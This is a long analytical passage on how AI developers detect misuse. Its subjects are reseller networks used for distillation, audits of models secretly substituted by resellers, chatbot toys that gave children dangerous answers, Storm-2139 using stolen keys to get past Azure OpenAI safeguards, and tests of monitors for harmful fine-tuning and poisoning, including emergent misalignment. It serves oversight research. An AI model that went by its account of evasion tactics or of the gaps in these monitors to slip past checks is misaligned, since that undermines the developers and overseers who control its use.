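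A bank puzzled by a payment can ask the customer for an invoice. An AI developer could similarly ask a deployer to show that somebody reviews its hiring decisions, or that the owner of a network had agreed to a test. Some of this evidence should already exist. If a customer's AI agents can take sensitive actions in cybersecurity work, OpenAI tells the customer to check each action against the approved scope, pause risky ones for human approval and keep audit logs. Those logs would supply much of the missing context, but the customer writes and holds them, and the developer can read them only if the customer agrees or the contract allows it.

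## What has been observed about resellers of model access

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese AI laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of training their own models on Claude's answers, a practice called distillation. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the three had more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell access in China, so the laboratories went through resellers.

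That is roughly 700 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could reach in a few weeks. Individual requests could also look ordinary. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning in full. Sending that once would not get a customer banned, but it became suspicious when hundreds of coordinated accounts sent tens of thousands of variations, all aimed at the same narrow skill.

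### What gave the laboratories away

Anthropic attributed the campaigns largely through metadata, the information that comes with a request, such as its time and network address.

| Laboratory | Exchanges | What it wanted from Claude | Signals that Anthropic reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Step-by-step reasoning, graded answers, and inoffensive replies to politically sensitive questions | Accounts with identical traffic patterns, coordinated timing and shared payment methods, and metadata that led to particular researchers |
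| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Coding, data analysis, image recognition and the use of tools and computers | Metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and the use of tools | Metadata and technical infrastructure, with timing that fitted the company's public product plans |

Most of these signals come from comparing accounts, much as shared addresses exposed many of Danske Bank's suspicious customers. Moonshot's campaign was harder to recognise because its hundreds of accounts were of different types and used several routes to the model. Resellers also spread traffic over other companies' cloud platforms, where Anthropic generally cannot read requests. In some cases, other companies in the industry had seen the same people on their own systems and helped confirm who they were.

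Anthropic detected the MiniMax campaign while it was still running, before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. A developer can learn a lot by watching an active campaign, but the copying continues while it watches. Anthropic does not say when it cut off the accounts.

One reseller network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation traffic with requests from unrelated customers. Anthropic interprets the mixing as a way to avoid detection, but a reseller with many kinds of customers would produce mixed traffic even if it weren't trying to hide anything.

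### A market with many customers

Zilan Qian, a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab, favours that second explanation. In a 2026 article for ChinaTalk, Qian described resellers, known in Chinese as "transfer stations", that serve students, professors, programmers and hobbyists as well as AI laboratories. A White House memo of April 2026 had warned of Chinese distillation campaigns using "tens of thousands of proxy accounts". Qian argues that the White House and Anthropic both mistook an ordinary grey market for a system that laboratories had designed to copy American models. Qian's account relies on public discussions, desk research and informal conversations, which are better evidence of how the trade works than of how large it is.

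Reporters have also found the trade operating fairly openly. The Information's *How China's Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market* describes an office building in Beijing's Haidian district where six of about 30 tenants sold access to Claude and other models, according to one occupant. Feldman and two co-authors open their November study for Lawfare, a legal and security publication, with what appears to be the same building. The resellers in that study advertise on the shopping site Taobao and on GitHub and Telegram, and take payment in yuan through WeChat or Alipay.

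These accounts are less independent than they look. The Lawfare study links to The Information's article, and much of the other coverage in effect relies on it too. 안 (2026), in *중국의 토큰 그레이마켓...미국AI 정가 10%에 판매*, retells the article for Korean readers, and IANS's *Underground market for Anthropic’s Claude surges in China to circumvent blockage* (2026) also summarises someone else's report. A reader could find the six tenants mentioned in several sources, but the claim would still rest on one occupant's word.

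Payment records are another kind of evidence. Chainalysis' *How Chinese AI Proxy Services Gain Access to U.S. Models* (2026) examines cryptocurrency's role in the market. Chainalysis sells tools for tracing cryptocurrency payments, so it has a reason to stress their importance. Records of these payments would also leave out customers who pay in yuan.

### Who makes money from resale

Resellers typically charge 70 to 90% less than the official price. They can do so partly because few run the whole operation. Qian and *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access* both describe a chain of specialists.

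| Layer | What it supplies | How it profits |
|---|---|---|
| Account suppliers | Accounts that they have registered in bulk, bought or stolen | By selling accounts whose free credits, discounts or unused quotas cost them little |
| Identity suppliers | Phone numbers, documents and sometimes real people who pass an identity check | By charging for each check |
| Relay operators | A server that forwards customers' requests through a pool of accounts | Through a mark-up, and in some cases by supplying a cheaper model or selling customers' data |
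| Retail resellers | Small amounts of access, bought wholesale | Through a second mark-up |

Resellers can also exploit flat-price subscriptions. A person who pays $200 a month for heavy use can divide the allowance among several customers, although the same usage would cost far more through the API. The developer bears that cost, so it has a financial reason to stop this kind of resale even if nobody uses the model for harm.

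Chinese developers call reselling model access "one fish, three meals". The name refers to three sources of profit: marking up the price of access, substituting a cheaper model or inflating the bill, and logging everything customers send and receive. A programmer's long session with Claude is valuable to a company training its own model because it shows a real problem, the steps taken and often whether the answer worked. Several Chinese developers told Qian, or wrote publicly, that the real profit is in the logs, but Qian could not verify that relay operators systematically collect and sell them. Collections of Claude's reasoning with no clear origin do circulate online, which makes the claim plausible but does not prove it.

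If operators do sell logs, a laboratory could distill Claude by training on answers that had already left Anthropic's computers, without sending Claude any requests itself. Each relay customer would be a real programmer with ordinary questions, so Anthropic would have no campaign of repetitive prompts to detect.

Modular supply chains also recover quickly. If a developer bans a relay's accounts, the operator can buy more from the same suppliers, and Qian says a replacement can be running within hours. In April 2026 Anthropic began asking some users for government-issued photo ID and a live selfie. According to Qian, such checks have created a market for other people's identities, and recruiters look for willing people in poorer countries. Someone may later use those people's faces to open bank accounts. Stricter checks raise the price of an account, but they also put people who never use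 the model at risk of identity fraud.

### How many relays

In September 2026, researchers at the security company Team Cymru published a count of servers that relay requests from China to American models. They confirmed 10,867 relays in eight days of scanning data, and the number later grew to more than 80,000 (Markovic, 2026, *80,000 relay servers help users in China*). This is why news reports give the count as either 10,800 or 80,000. Details such as the software the relays used come from the smaller set.

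Nearly all of the first 10,867 relays ran one of two free programs published by the same developer. The newer program's web page lists 26 commercial sponsors, of which 15 sell access to AI models through relays and two sell accounts. The relays were on 457 networks, and no hosting company hosted more than about 11% of them, so no single company could shut down the market by removing its customers.

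The number of relays doesn't show how many resellers there are, because one business can run hundreds of relays and some programmers set up their own so that no operator can read their requests. The rise from 10,867 to more than 80,000 relays may reflect longer searching as well as growth in the market.

Team Cymru could see how much data moved but could not read it. Over 4,000 addresses in China and Hong Kong connected to one group of 304 relays and uploaded about 14 terabytes in eight days. Seventeen relays connected directly to Anthropic's API, sending about 81 gigabytes and receiving about 1.4 gigabytes. Team Cymru thought this could fit large-scale automated querying but could not confirm distillation. The proportions fit ordinary programming at least as well, because coding tools resend long files with each request and may get back only a few changed lines. A laboratory collecting answers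 to train on would probably want longer ones.

The researchers gave the relays' addresses to the AI companies concerned, which could use them to estimate how many relays they had missed. In an invented example, a developer has found 5,000 relays and outsiders have found 10,000, with 2,000 on both lists. The developer has therefore found a fifth of the outsiders' relays. If it has also found a fifth of all relays, there are about 25,000 in total. The real number would be higher if some relays are easy for everyone to find, because those would appear on both lists and make the developer's coverage look better than it is.

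### Paying for one model and getting another

A customer who buys from a relay sees only a model's name and some answers. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, tested whether the name was true. They began with research papers whose published code sent requests to an unofficial address, and found 17 resale services used in 187 papers. Individuals without a verifiable identity ran 15 of the 17. The researchers then tested three popular services between September and December 2025, buying eight models from each. (Qian mistakenly writes that they audited all 17.)

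To identify the models, they used the program LLMmap, which sends each model carefully chosen questions. Models differ in how they phrase answers, refuse requests or describe themselves, so their responses help identify them. The program compares the responses with those from known models and reports the closest match and a distance that shows how close it is.

Eleven of the 24 combinations of service and model matched the wrong model, which is the source of the 45.83% figure in press reports and the paper's summary. These mismatches were of different kinds. Another three combinations matched the right model but at a suspiciously large distance.

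| What the answers most resembled | Number |
|---|---|
| A small open-weight model from another developer | 4 |
| An older version from the same developer, or one without extended reasoning | 3 |
| A larger or newer model from the same developer | 4 |

The first two rows look like sellers saving money. The third is less obviously so, since these customers seem to have received a better model than they ordered. A relay may simply send requests to whatever models its accounts can access. One service charged about seven times the official price for the older Google model it seemed to replace with a newer one, so it could easily afford the difference.

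Zhang and colleagues checked the method on services they had set up themselves, half of them honest. The method wrongly flagged an honest service 3% of the time and missed a substitution 5% of the time. If all 24 combinations were honest, the method would wrongly flag about one, so false alarms at this rate cannot explain 11. A second test, which compares large samples of answers statistically without identifying the model, also found differences in most cases.

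The method is less reliable at identifying the substitute. Two services sold a "GPT-5" that most resembled GLM-4-9B, a small Chinese model. But on a difficult mathematics test they scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the real GPT-5, and a model that small should have done far worse. The services may have used a stronger model that was missing from the program's database.

Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 83.82% of a set of medical exam questions correctly through the official API but only about 37% through the three services. The largest gap, 47.21 percentage points, was the biggest loss of quality in the study, but it was not evidence of a swapped model, because the fingerprints matched the right model at all three services. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the services ran the real model with its reasoning reduced or switched off to save money, though they could not confirm it.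 So a service can pass an identity check and still sell something much worse than the original, and price was not a guide to quality in the study either.

These results come from three services a year ago, and four of the 17 services have since closed. Even so, when a relay secretly substitutes another model, its customer never reaches the developer's systems, so counts of relays or their users overstate how many people get access to the advertised models.

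A developer could run a better test than outsiders can. It could buy access from a reseller, send an unusual phrase and search its own records for it. If the phrase turned up, the developer could identify the account the reseller was using and look for others linked to it. If the phrase did not turn up, the reseller probably substituted another model or sent the request by a route where the developer keeps no records.

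### Accusations that outsiders cannot check

Anthropic says it attributed each campaign to a particular laboratory "with high confidence", but it has not published the network addresses, payment details or staff profiles it relied on, so readers cannot check the attribution. It has good reasons to withhold this evidence, since publishing it would expose personal data and show other resellers how to avoid detection. An independent auditor could examine the records in confidence, as the FTC arranged for Western Union's records.

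TechInformed reported at the time that none of the three laboratories had responded publicly to the accusations or answered requests for comment. That early silence is little evidence for or against the accusations, since lawyers often advise companies not to comment.

OpenAI later made a similar accusation. *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* (OpenAI, 30 September 2026) describes an attempt since early July to extract its models' protected reasoning, the working notes that users do not normally see. OpenAI says the people involved did not break its encryption or reach stored conversations. *OpenAI reveals 'novel' encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) reports that OpenAI blamed people associated with Moonshot for parts of the campaign but offered no hard evidence.

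The case against Moonshot is somewhat stronger because two developers have accused it rather than one. But both compete with Moonshot, and the second accusation may not be fully independent of the first, because Anthropic shares technical indicators with other laboratories. Warnings from the American government may also rest partly on the same companies' data.

Anthropic also had a policy argument to make, as it has long supported restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. Some people cite the progress of Chinese laboratories as a sign that these restrictions do not work. Anthropic replies that this progress depends "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. The number of exchanges cannot establish that, because it does not show how much they improved the Chinese models. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges are few for training a leading model, though carefully chosen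 examples can improve a model more than their number suggests.

Commentators also disagree about whether distillation is wrong at all. CNAS (2026), an American think tank, notes that developers routinely distil their own models and that OpenAI offers business customers tools for it. Klaassen (2026), in *The AI Model Distillation Paradox*, objects that Washington defends American laboratories that train on the world's writing, but calls it an attack when Chinese laboratories train on American models' outputs. Fortune (2026) also covered disagreement over where standard practice ends and theft begins. The objection to calling distillation theft is strong, but it does not excuse giving false account details or obtaining access that the seller has refused, which are what a developer's monitoring has to find.

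The largest gap in the evidence is undetected campaigns. Anthropic's figure of 24,000 accounts covers only those it detected, so it does not indicate the total, just as the number of employees Wells Fargo dismissed did not indicate how many were cheating.

The cases show that a developer can find coordinated misuse across thousands of accounts when it wants to. In these cases it had a commercial motive, because distillation helps its competitors and shared subscriptions cost it money. Western Union had the opposite incentive with its London agents. Success against resellers is therefore weak evidence that a developer would look as hard at a large customer who pays in full.

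### The closures of November 2026

On 7 and 8 November 2026, many people found that OpenAI had closed their accounts. 章 (2026), in *ChatGPT突然大规模封号，包括付费用户*, reported complaints on Reddit and Chinese developer forums that accounts, including $200-a-month Pro subscriptions, had stopped working without warning. EconoTimes (2026), in *OpenAI Users Report Closures of Free API, Shared Team and Pro Accounts*, reported that some users lost access to saved chats and memories, but described the reports as unverified.

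*突发：OpenAI开始大规模封号*, from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 (2026), grouped complaints about OpenAI's account closures by type of account. The closures seemed to fall most heavily on people who had sold free API credits, shared a subscription or team account, or turned subscriptions into API access for others. Student accounts and accounts from countries with low prices were also common. One would expect a campaign against resale to hit these accounts. But some people said they had never shared or resold anything, and one said they had only used the free version to read academic papers.

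OpenAI had not explained the early November account closures by 8 November, so users guessed at the reasons. A few days earlier, it had limited how many paid accounts could use the same device or payment card, and its approval rule for gateways was due to take effect on 20 November. That day, OpenAI published *Combatting adversarial distillation*, on how it detects and acts against distillation. Drawing on that publication, *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (新智元, 2026) reports that OpenAI closes whole networks of linked accounts, thousands or even tens of thousands in a week, and that closures rose over the summer. This makes a campaign against resale the most likely explanation for the early November closures, though it does not explain any particular one.

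The complaints about bans are hard to weigh because people who resold access have good reason to deny it. But at least one earlier ban was a mistake. OpenAI closed a security researcher's account for "Cyber Abuse" after the researcher did reverse engineering work (taking software apart to see how it works). Eleven days later it apologised, restored the account and said it had never prohibited reverse engineering.

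Even a low error rate would affect many people. If OpenAI closed 20,000 accounts in a week and was wrong about 1% of them, 200 people would lose their accounts unfairly. Closing whole networks makes some errors more likely, because the links that expose a reseller also connect innocent people. A family may share a payment card, and a university's students may share a network address. Location is a weak signal for the same reason. Okta, which sells identity-checking software, writes that Anthropic built a system to detect abusive accounts in Asian time zones, where many lawful customers also live, and then said it would remove the system because it had developed other methods.

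A customer who loses an account by mistake needs to be able to appeal quickly to someone who can see why the software linked it to the other accounts. An 11-day wait like the researcher's would be a nuisance to someone using the model to read papers, but a company that had built its product on the model could lose customers in that time.

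## Incidents at companies that build on AI models

Resellers try to hide from AI developers, but most deployers have no reason to, and some advertise which model their product uses. Outsiders still know little about how often such products go wrong. Nobody has yet published an investigation of an AI incident as thorough as the reports on Danske Bank and Wells Fargo, for which lawyers searched millions of internal documents. The public record is mostly outside tests, court filings and remarks to reporters.

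Three incidents from 2025 and 2026 are documented well enough to examine what the developer could see, who noticed the problem first and how long it took to act. They involve a toymaker, a group using stolen credentials and a military contractor. The cases were chosen because they became public, so they cannot be used to estimate how common misconduct is. They also do not show the risks of altered models, because none of them depended on fine-tuning.

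### A teddy bear that ran on GPT-4o

In 2025 the US PIRG Education Fund, an American consumer group, spent less than $500 on four toys with built-in chatbots for its yearly toy safety report, *Trouble in Toyland 2025* (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025). One toy could not hold an internet connection. The report describes adult researchers' conversations with the other three.

| Toy | Questions about dangerous household objects | Longer conversations |
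|---|---|---|
| Grok, a stuffed rocket from Curio (unrelated to the AI model Grok) | Refused most, but suggested where to find plastic bags | Kept to clear limits |
| Miko 3, a small robot | Refused most, but suggested where to find plastic bags and matches | Kept little or no memory of earlier messages, so topics could not build up |
| Kumma, a teddy bear from the Singapore company FoloToy | Suggested where to find knives, pills, matches and plastic bags | Discussed sexual topics in explicit detail and raised new ones unprompted |

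Kumma ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o by default, though its owner could choose another model on a web page. Curio lists OpenAI among the companies that may receive a child's data, so its rocket may have used an OpenAI model too. If it did, much of the difference between the two toys came from the safeguards each toymaker added.

The researchers raised the sexual topics themselves, sometimes persistently, and thought a child was unlikely to ask in the same way. The toys' answers also varied between attempts. The tests therefore show what the bear could say, but not how often children heard it.

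If FoloToy used OpenAI's API directly, OpenAI received what the testers said to the bear, and its models generated the bear's answers. OpenAI had acknowledged in August 2025 that its models' safeguards can become less reliable as a conversation goes on, and a talking toy is designed for long conversations. The longer tests exposed this same weakness. OpenAI told PIRG that it monitors its services for violations. In its published statements on the case, it mentions classifiers but doesn't say whether any had flagged FoloToy's traffic before the report.

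An adult may legitimately ask the same questions about sex, so the words alone would not necessarily have triggered an alarm. The answers were unacceptable because they came from a toy. FoloToy presumably instructed the model to speak as a friendly bear, which would have been a clue, but OpenAI may never have asked the company what it was making. Landymore reports in *Children's Toys Are Shipping With Adult AI Inside Them* that PIRG later tested how five AI companies sign up new developers. OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI asked for little more than an email address and a credit card number. Only Anthropic asked what the testers planned to build and whether it was for minors. PIRG then built chatbots that imitated a teddy bear on three of the platforms, each in less than 15 minutes.

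A toymaker could lie in reply to such a question, but most toymakers advertise to parents, so a developer could check the answer against the company's website. Asking would also give the developer a list of children's products to test first.

OpenAI could not have seen everything the bear said, because Kumma gave its most detailed instructions for lighting a match after the researchers had switched it to a model from the French developer Mistral. OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn* (2025) nevertheless mentions the advice on matches when it explains why OpenAI acted. A developer that reads every request it receives may still see only part of how a product behaves, because the deployer can send other requests to a competitor.

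### One day to suspend, and a year of doubt

PIRG published its report on 13 November 2025. The next day, PIRG announced that OpenAI had suspended FoloToy for breaking OpenAI's policies, according to CNN's *Sales of AI-enabled teddy bear suspended after it gave advice on BDSM* (2025). That was faster than the responses at Danske Bank or Western Union. But the one-day count starts when a national report was published, and the public record does not show how long the bear had been giving such answers.

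FoloToy stopped selling the Kumma bear and reviewed its safeguards for about a week. Malay Mail (2025) reported that the company was selling the bear again by 28 November. In *Building AI Toys for Families*, FoloToy stresses that no regulator had made it stop selling the toy. It says it tightened its content rules and now enforces them in its own cloud system, where users cannot change them.

The bear had improved by December, when PIRG found that it no longer explained sexual practices or how to light a match. Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026) reports that in tests a year later, the bear cut off inappropriate conversations even after long chats. FoloToy credits its new safeguards, but it may also have changed the underlying model, and it had good reason to expect another test. The record does not show how much OpenAI's suspension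 contributed.

The suspension may not have kept FoloToy from using OpenAI's models. When sales resumed, the web page for choosing the bear's AI model offered two versions of GPT-5.1, which OpenAI had released that month. Landymore, in *OpenAI Restores GPT Access for Teddy Bear That Recommended Pills and Knives*, took this as a sign that OpenAI had restored access, though neither company confirmed it. Months later, OpenAI told PIRG that FoloToy was still cut off, but FoloToy was still advertising GPT-5.1.

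FoloToy may have been advertising a model it did not have, or it may have opened an account under another name or bought access through a reseller. OpenAI could have investigated by buying one of the company's bears, saying an unusual phrase to it, and searching its own records for that phrase. It could investigate a reseller the same way.

The same test would have helped with Alilo, a Shenzhen toymaker that advertised its talking bunny as running on GPT-4o mini. *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids* (Harding, 2025) reports that OpenAI had no direct relationship with Alilo and had seen no API activity from its domain. OpenAI said it was investigating. The lack of activity is weak evidence that the bunny didn't use OpenAI's model, because requests can come from a server registered to someone else or pass through an intermediary. The bunny gave sexually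 explicit answers in PIRG's 2026 tests, for the second year running.

Shops have an advantage here because they can stop selling a toy without knowing which model is inside it. In November 2026 NBC News tested a plush cat that described historical atrocities in graphic detail. *AI-Powered “Safe Roleplay” Plushie for Kids Pulled From Shelves* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that Walmart, Target and Macy's agreed to withdraw it from their online stores after NBC contacted them. *Amazon Removing AI-Powered Toys After Series of “Chucky”-Like Incidents* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that Amazon was removing most toys with AI chatbots by 2 December. More than 155 child safety groups and experts had asked it to, and PIRG and NBC had both published new tests. In each of these cases, consumer groups and reporters without access to anybody's API supplied the evidence by buying the product and talking to it.

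### Storm-2139 and the stolen keys

Unlike a toymaker, the ten unidentified people whom Microsoft sued in December 2024 had no contract that a developer could enforce. They used "stolen customer credentials and custom-designed software" to enter Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, which hosts OpenAI's models, according to the amended complaint filed two months later (Microsoft, 2025). Microsoft alleges that they used the service to make images that its terms forbid, including sexual images of real people without their consent.

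Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) divides the group, which Microsoft calls Storm-2139, into creators, providers and end users. This structure resembles the resale market, where the person who types the request may never meet the person who obtained the account.

The members collected credentials that customers had left exposed in public sources, as The Record reports, so they did not need to break into the customers' own systems. A programmer might, for example, post code online and forget that it contains an API key. Anyone who finds the key can then send requests that look, at first sight, like the customer's own.

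Microsoft's software might correctly flag a forbidden image, but because the key was stolen, the account would belong to an innocent company that Microsoft could easily mistake for the culprit. Suspending the account would stop the images made with that key, but it would also disrupt the victim's business, and the group could switch to another stolen key. To recognise the theft, Microsoft would have to notice that the requests were unusual for that customer. For example, an accounting firm that suddenly generates thousands of pictures at night from foreign network addresses has probably had its key stolen.

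Microsoft, as the host, had the traffic and the customer records, so OpenAI would have depended on it to notice the theft. Microsoft's Digital Crimes Unit, which investigates abuse of the company's services, took the matter to a federal court in Virginia. The court issued a temporary restraining order and a preliminary injunction, and Microsoft used them to seize a website connected to the group.

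The lawsuit produced evidence. After the court unsealed the filings in January 2025, members of the group discussed the case in their own channels, and some blamed one another. Others published personal details about Microsoft's lawyers. By the end of February, Microsoft could name defendants. According to Akin Gump's *Microsoft Files Amended Complaint in Case Against Malicious Use*, the developers among them were in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. CyberScoop reports that Microsoft had also identified people in Illinois and Florida but withheld their names to avoid interfering with possible criminal investigations.

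The legal claims include racketeering, trespass to chattels (interfering with somebody else's property) and tortious interference (wrongly disrupting somebody else's business relations). These claims matter because a usage policy is hard to enforce against people who never agreed to it. But a defendant in a country that does not cooperate with American courts can ignore an injunction.

All of these are Microsoft's allegations. Microsoft left the images and prompts out of its filings to avoid spreading them further, so readers cannot judge how well its safeguards worked. It says only that the group had to make deliberate efforts to get past them.

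Microsoft pursued the group across several countries within months. It had little to gain from leaving the group alone, because the members were not customers and the keys they stole exposed Microsoft's customers to harm. Microsoft's first review of the Israeli military's use of its technology concerned a government customer and found no evidence of a breach. The two cases differ in many ways, but they fit the pattern at Western Union, which found it hardest to act against agents who brought in business.

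### A question about the Venezuela raid

On 3 January 2026, American special operations forces raided Venezuela and captured its president, Nicolás Maduro. Six weeks later, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the military had used Anthropic's Claude in the operation. The military got the model through Palantir, a data company whose software the Defense Department uses widely. Reuters could not immediately verify the report (*US used Anthropic's Claude during the Venezuela raid, WSJ reports*, 2026), but Axios cited two sources of its own for the same claim (*Pentagon's use of Claude during Maduro raid sparks Anthropic feud*, 2026).

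Claude's role in the raid remains unclear, and the reports do not establish that anybody broke Anthropic's rules. They show more about what a developer can learn when its model reaches a secretive customer through another company. According to a senior official quoted in Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026), an Anthropic executive asked a Palantir executive whether Claude had been used in the raid. If the official is right, Anthropic could not confidently answer that question from its own records.

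The official represented one side of a dispute. Anthropic would not comment on any specific operation, but it told reporters that all use of Claude must comply with its policies and that "we work closely with our partners to ensure compliance", according to Fox News' *AI tool Claude helped capture Venezuelan dictator Maduro in US military raid*. It also disputes that its question was meant to signal disapproval of an operation, Scientific American reports.

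Asking the deployer is about the mildest form of oversight, and banks do it whenever they query a payment. In this case the question alarmed Pentagon officials, who said they would re-evaluate the partnership. One told Axios that "everything's on the table", including ending the partnership, though the military would first need an orderly replacement. Part of the Pentagon's concern was that Claude might unexpectedly block some applications.

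Palantir may not have wanted the same limits as Anthropic either. Fortune (2026) reports that its chief executive, Alex Karp, thought technology companies should agree on limits for work with domestic agencies, but favoured "wide license" for the Defense Department. Anthropic therefore depended for information on a company whose chief executive saw less need for restrictions and whose business depended on the same customer. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a subordinate in such a position volunteers little. This does not show that Palantir concealed anything, and much of what it knew may have been classified, which would have made it unlawful to tell Anthropic.

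### When the supplier's control becomes the risk

The disagreement over the raid was part of a longer negotiation in which Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions. The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers whose products could endanger government systems. The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026) describes how the dispute went to court.

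Two courts ruled differently on similar designations of Anthropic as a supply chain risk, which were made under different laws. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that one was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the other, two to one. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

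The government's position has a practical basis. A commander who relies on a model during an operation needs to know it will still work the next day. A supplier that can retrain the model, make it refuse certain tasks or withdraw it could affect the outcome without answering to voters. The supplier might do so by accident, through an update that makes the model more cautious. On this view, elected officials and the law should set the limits on military force, and a contractor's usage policy should not add to them.

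There is also a good case for Anthropic. Sellers often attach conditions to what they sell, and a buyer who dislikes the conditions can go elsewhere. Labeling the seller a security risk goes much further than declining to buy. A developer may also know better than its customer where a model is unreliable, which is a reason for caution about weapons that act without human approval. The California ruling supports Anthropic's complaint that the government was punishing it for its views.

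The hardest question is whether the majority's reasoning can be limited to Anthropic. Every developer influences its models by training them, so if that ability alone made a supplier dangerous, OpenAI and Google would be dangerous too. The government can answer that Anthropic had shown it would insist on limits, and that a supplier's willingness to use its control matters as much as the control itself. But by that reasoning, a developer that openly enforces its policy looks riskier to the government than one that has the same powers and never uses them.

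The ruling concerns one government designation and does not forbid developers from monitoring ordinary customers, but it gives other customers with sensitive work an argument against supervision. A hospital or a power company could also say that it cannot depend on a model that someone else may alter or switch off. It might ask for a fixed version that runs on its own computers and sends nothing back to the developer. That would protect it from sudden changes, but the developer would know as little about how the model is used as it does with open weights.

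A contract could separate some of these powers. The developer might promise not to change the model without notice, and the customer might let an independent auditor with the necessary security clearance examine how it uses the model. The auditor could report whether the customer had kept to the agreed limits, while keeping the operation itself secret. Both sides would still have to agree on the limits first, which Anthropic and the Pentagon had failed to do.

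## Tests of methods for monitoring fine-tuning and model use

The right to inspect a customer's training data or requests is useful only if the developer can recognise misconduct in them. A monitoring method's *detection rate* is the share of harmful cases it flags, and its *false alarm rate* is the share of harmless cases it flags. A developer can usually raise the detection rate by tolerating more false alarms, so judging a method requires both figures.

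### Screening the training data

Developers do not offer hosted fine-tuning for every model. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, reported that in late 2025 Anthropic offered fine-tuning only for Claude 3 Haiku, an older and smaller model, while Google offered it for several models up to Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The simplest check is to run a content filter over each example in a training file and reject the file if too many are harmful. This should stop someone who openly trains a model to answer forbidden questions. But the Frontier Model Forum notes that a few dozen harmful examples can undo a model's safety training, so the filter may have to find them among many thousands of others.

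Fine-tuning a model on one narrow subject can change how it behaves on others, so a harmless-looking training file is weak assurance that the resulting model will behave well. Betley and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent misalignment*, fine-tuned models on code with security flaws, and the models began to misbehave on subjects unrelated to code. A version of the data that presented such code as teaching material did not have this effect.

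*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that the misbehaviour fine-tuning can cause is broad but uneven, so a developer that asks the fine-tuned model only a few questions may miss it. The original model's internal activity on a question helped predict how badly the fine-tuned model would answer it, which might help developers choose what to ask.

### Testing the altered model

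A developer can also test a fine-tuned model without inspecting the fine-tuning data. The developer gives both the original and the fine-tuned model the same harmful requests, uses another model to judge the answers, and compares how often the original and fine-tuned models comply.

Tests of a fine-tuned model's answers can miss small amounts of harmful training data. *CANARY* (2026) mixed harmful medical advice into fine-tuning data in different proportions. The tests began to detect the advice only when it made up about 7.5% of the data, at which point four of 30 answers were harmful. At that threshold, a file of 10,000 examples could contain 700 harmful ones without the tests detecting them.

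Harmless patterns in a model's answers can cause false alarms. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) checks models for poisoning, in which someone plants training examples to bias a model on one task. In three runs on 48 clean models, it wrongly flagged one, two and one. Three of these four false alarms were for the same model, which had learnt to use the word "record" in nearly every answer to one kind of task. The method could not tell this from a planted bias without knowing what the model had trained on, but a developer that hosts the fine-tuning could check the training data.

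### Audits by AI agents

An AI agent can combine these checks. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) gave an agent the training data and access to both models. The agent reads some of the data, forms a suspicion, and asks both models questions to test it. It can also adapt a standard set of 330 harmful requests to what it has found. It then scores the risk from 0 to 10, and the developer decides what score triggers an alarm.

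The researchers tried this on eight harmful fine-tuned models and five harmless ones, auditing each one 20 times. The training data for all eight harmful models, including one trained on Betley's insecure code, had passed basic content moderation.

| What the agent could use | Detection with no false alarms | Detection with 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Questions to both models | 0% | 1.4% |
| Standard harmful requests | 0.6% | 19.4% |
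| Training data | 18.1% | 23.1% |
| Data and questions | 5.6% | 20.3% |
| Data, questions and adapted harmful requests | 45.3% | 47.7% |
| All tools, including data summaries and the ability to run code | 6.2% | 56.2% |
| Data and questions, with a further agent reviewing ten audits | 49.4% | 50.7% |

The best detection rate, 56.2%, depends on accepting a 1% false alarm rate, which means one false alarm in the 100 audits of harmless models. If the developer could not accept that one false alarm, detection with all tools would fall to 6.2%. Repeating the audit looks more dependable, since it caught about half of the harmful cases without any false alarms.

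Some false alarms were partly right. One harmless model, fine-tuned on Kashmiri text, occasionally failed to refuse harmful requests, though its answers were barely coherent. Flagging this model is an error if the developer wants to catch malicious customers, but useful if it wants to know which models have become less safe.

The agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4, and a current model might do better. But five harmless models cannot represent the variety of real customers' projects, and people who know how a developer screens fine-tuning may be able to evade the screening.

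### Checking one exchange at a time

Once a model is in use, the usual monitor is a classifier that reads each request, each answer or both. *Iris Content Guard* (2026) compared several, allowing each to flag at most 5% of safe items. Its own classifier, Iris, caught 78.6% of harmful requests and 93.2% of harmful answers, while the next best caught about 66% of each. A DeepSeek model had almost the same overall accuracy score on requests as Iris but caught only 46.6% of the harmful ones at this limit, a difference that comparing overall scores alone would miss.

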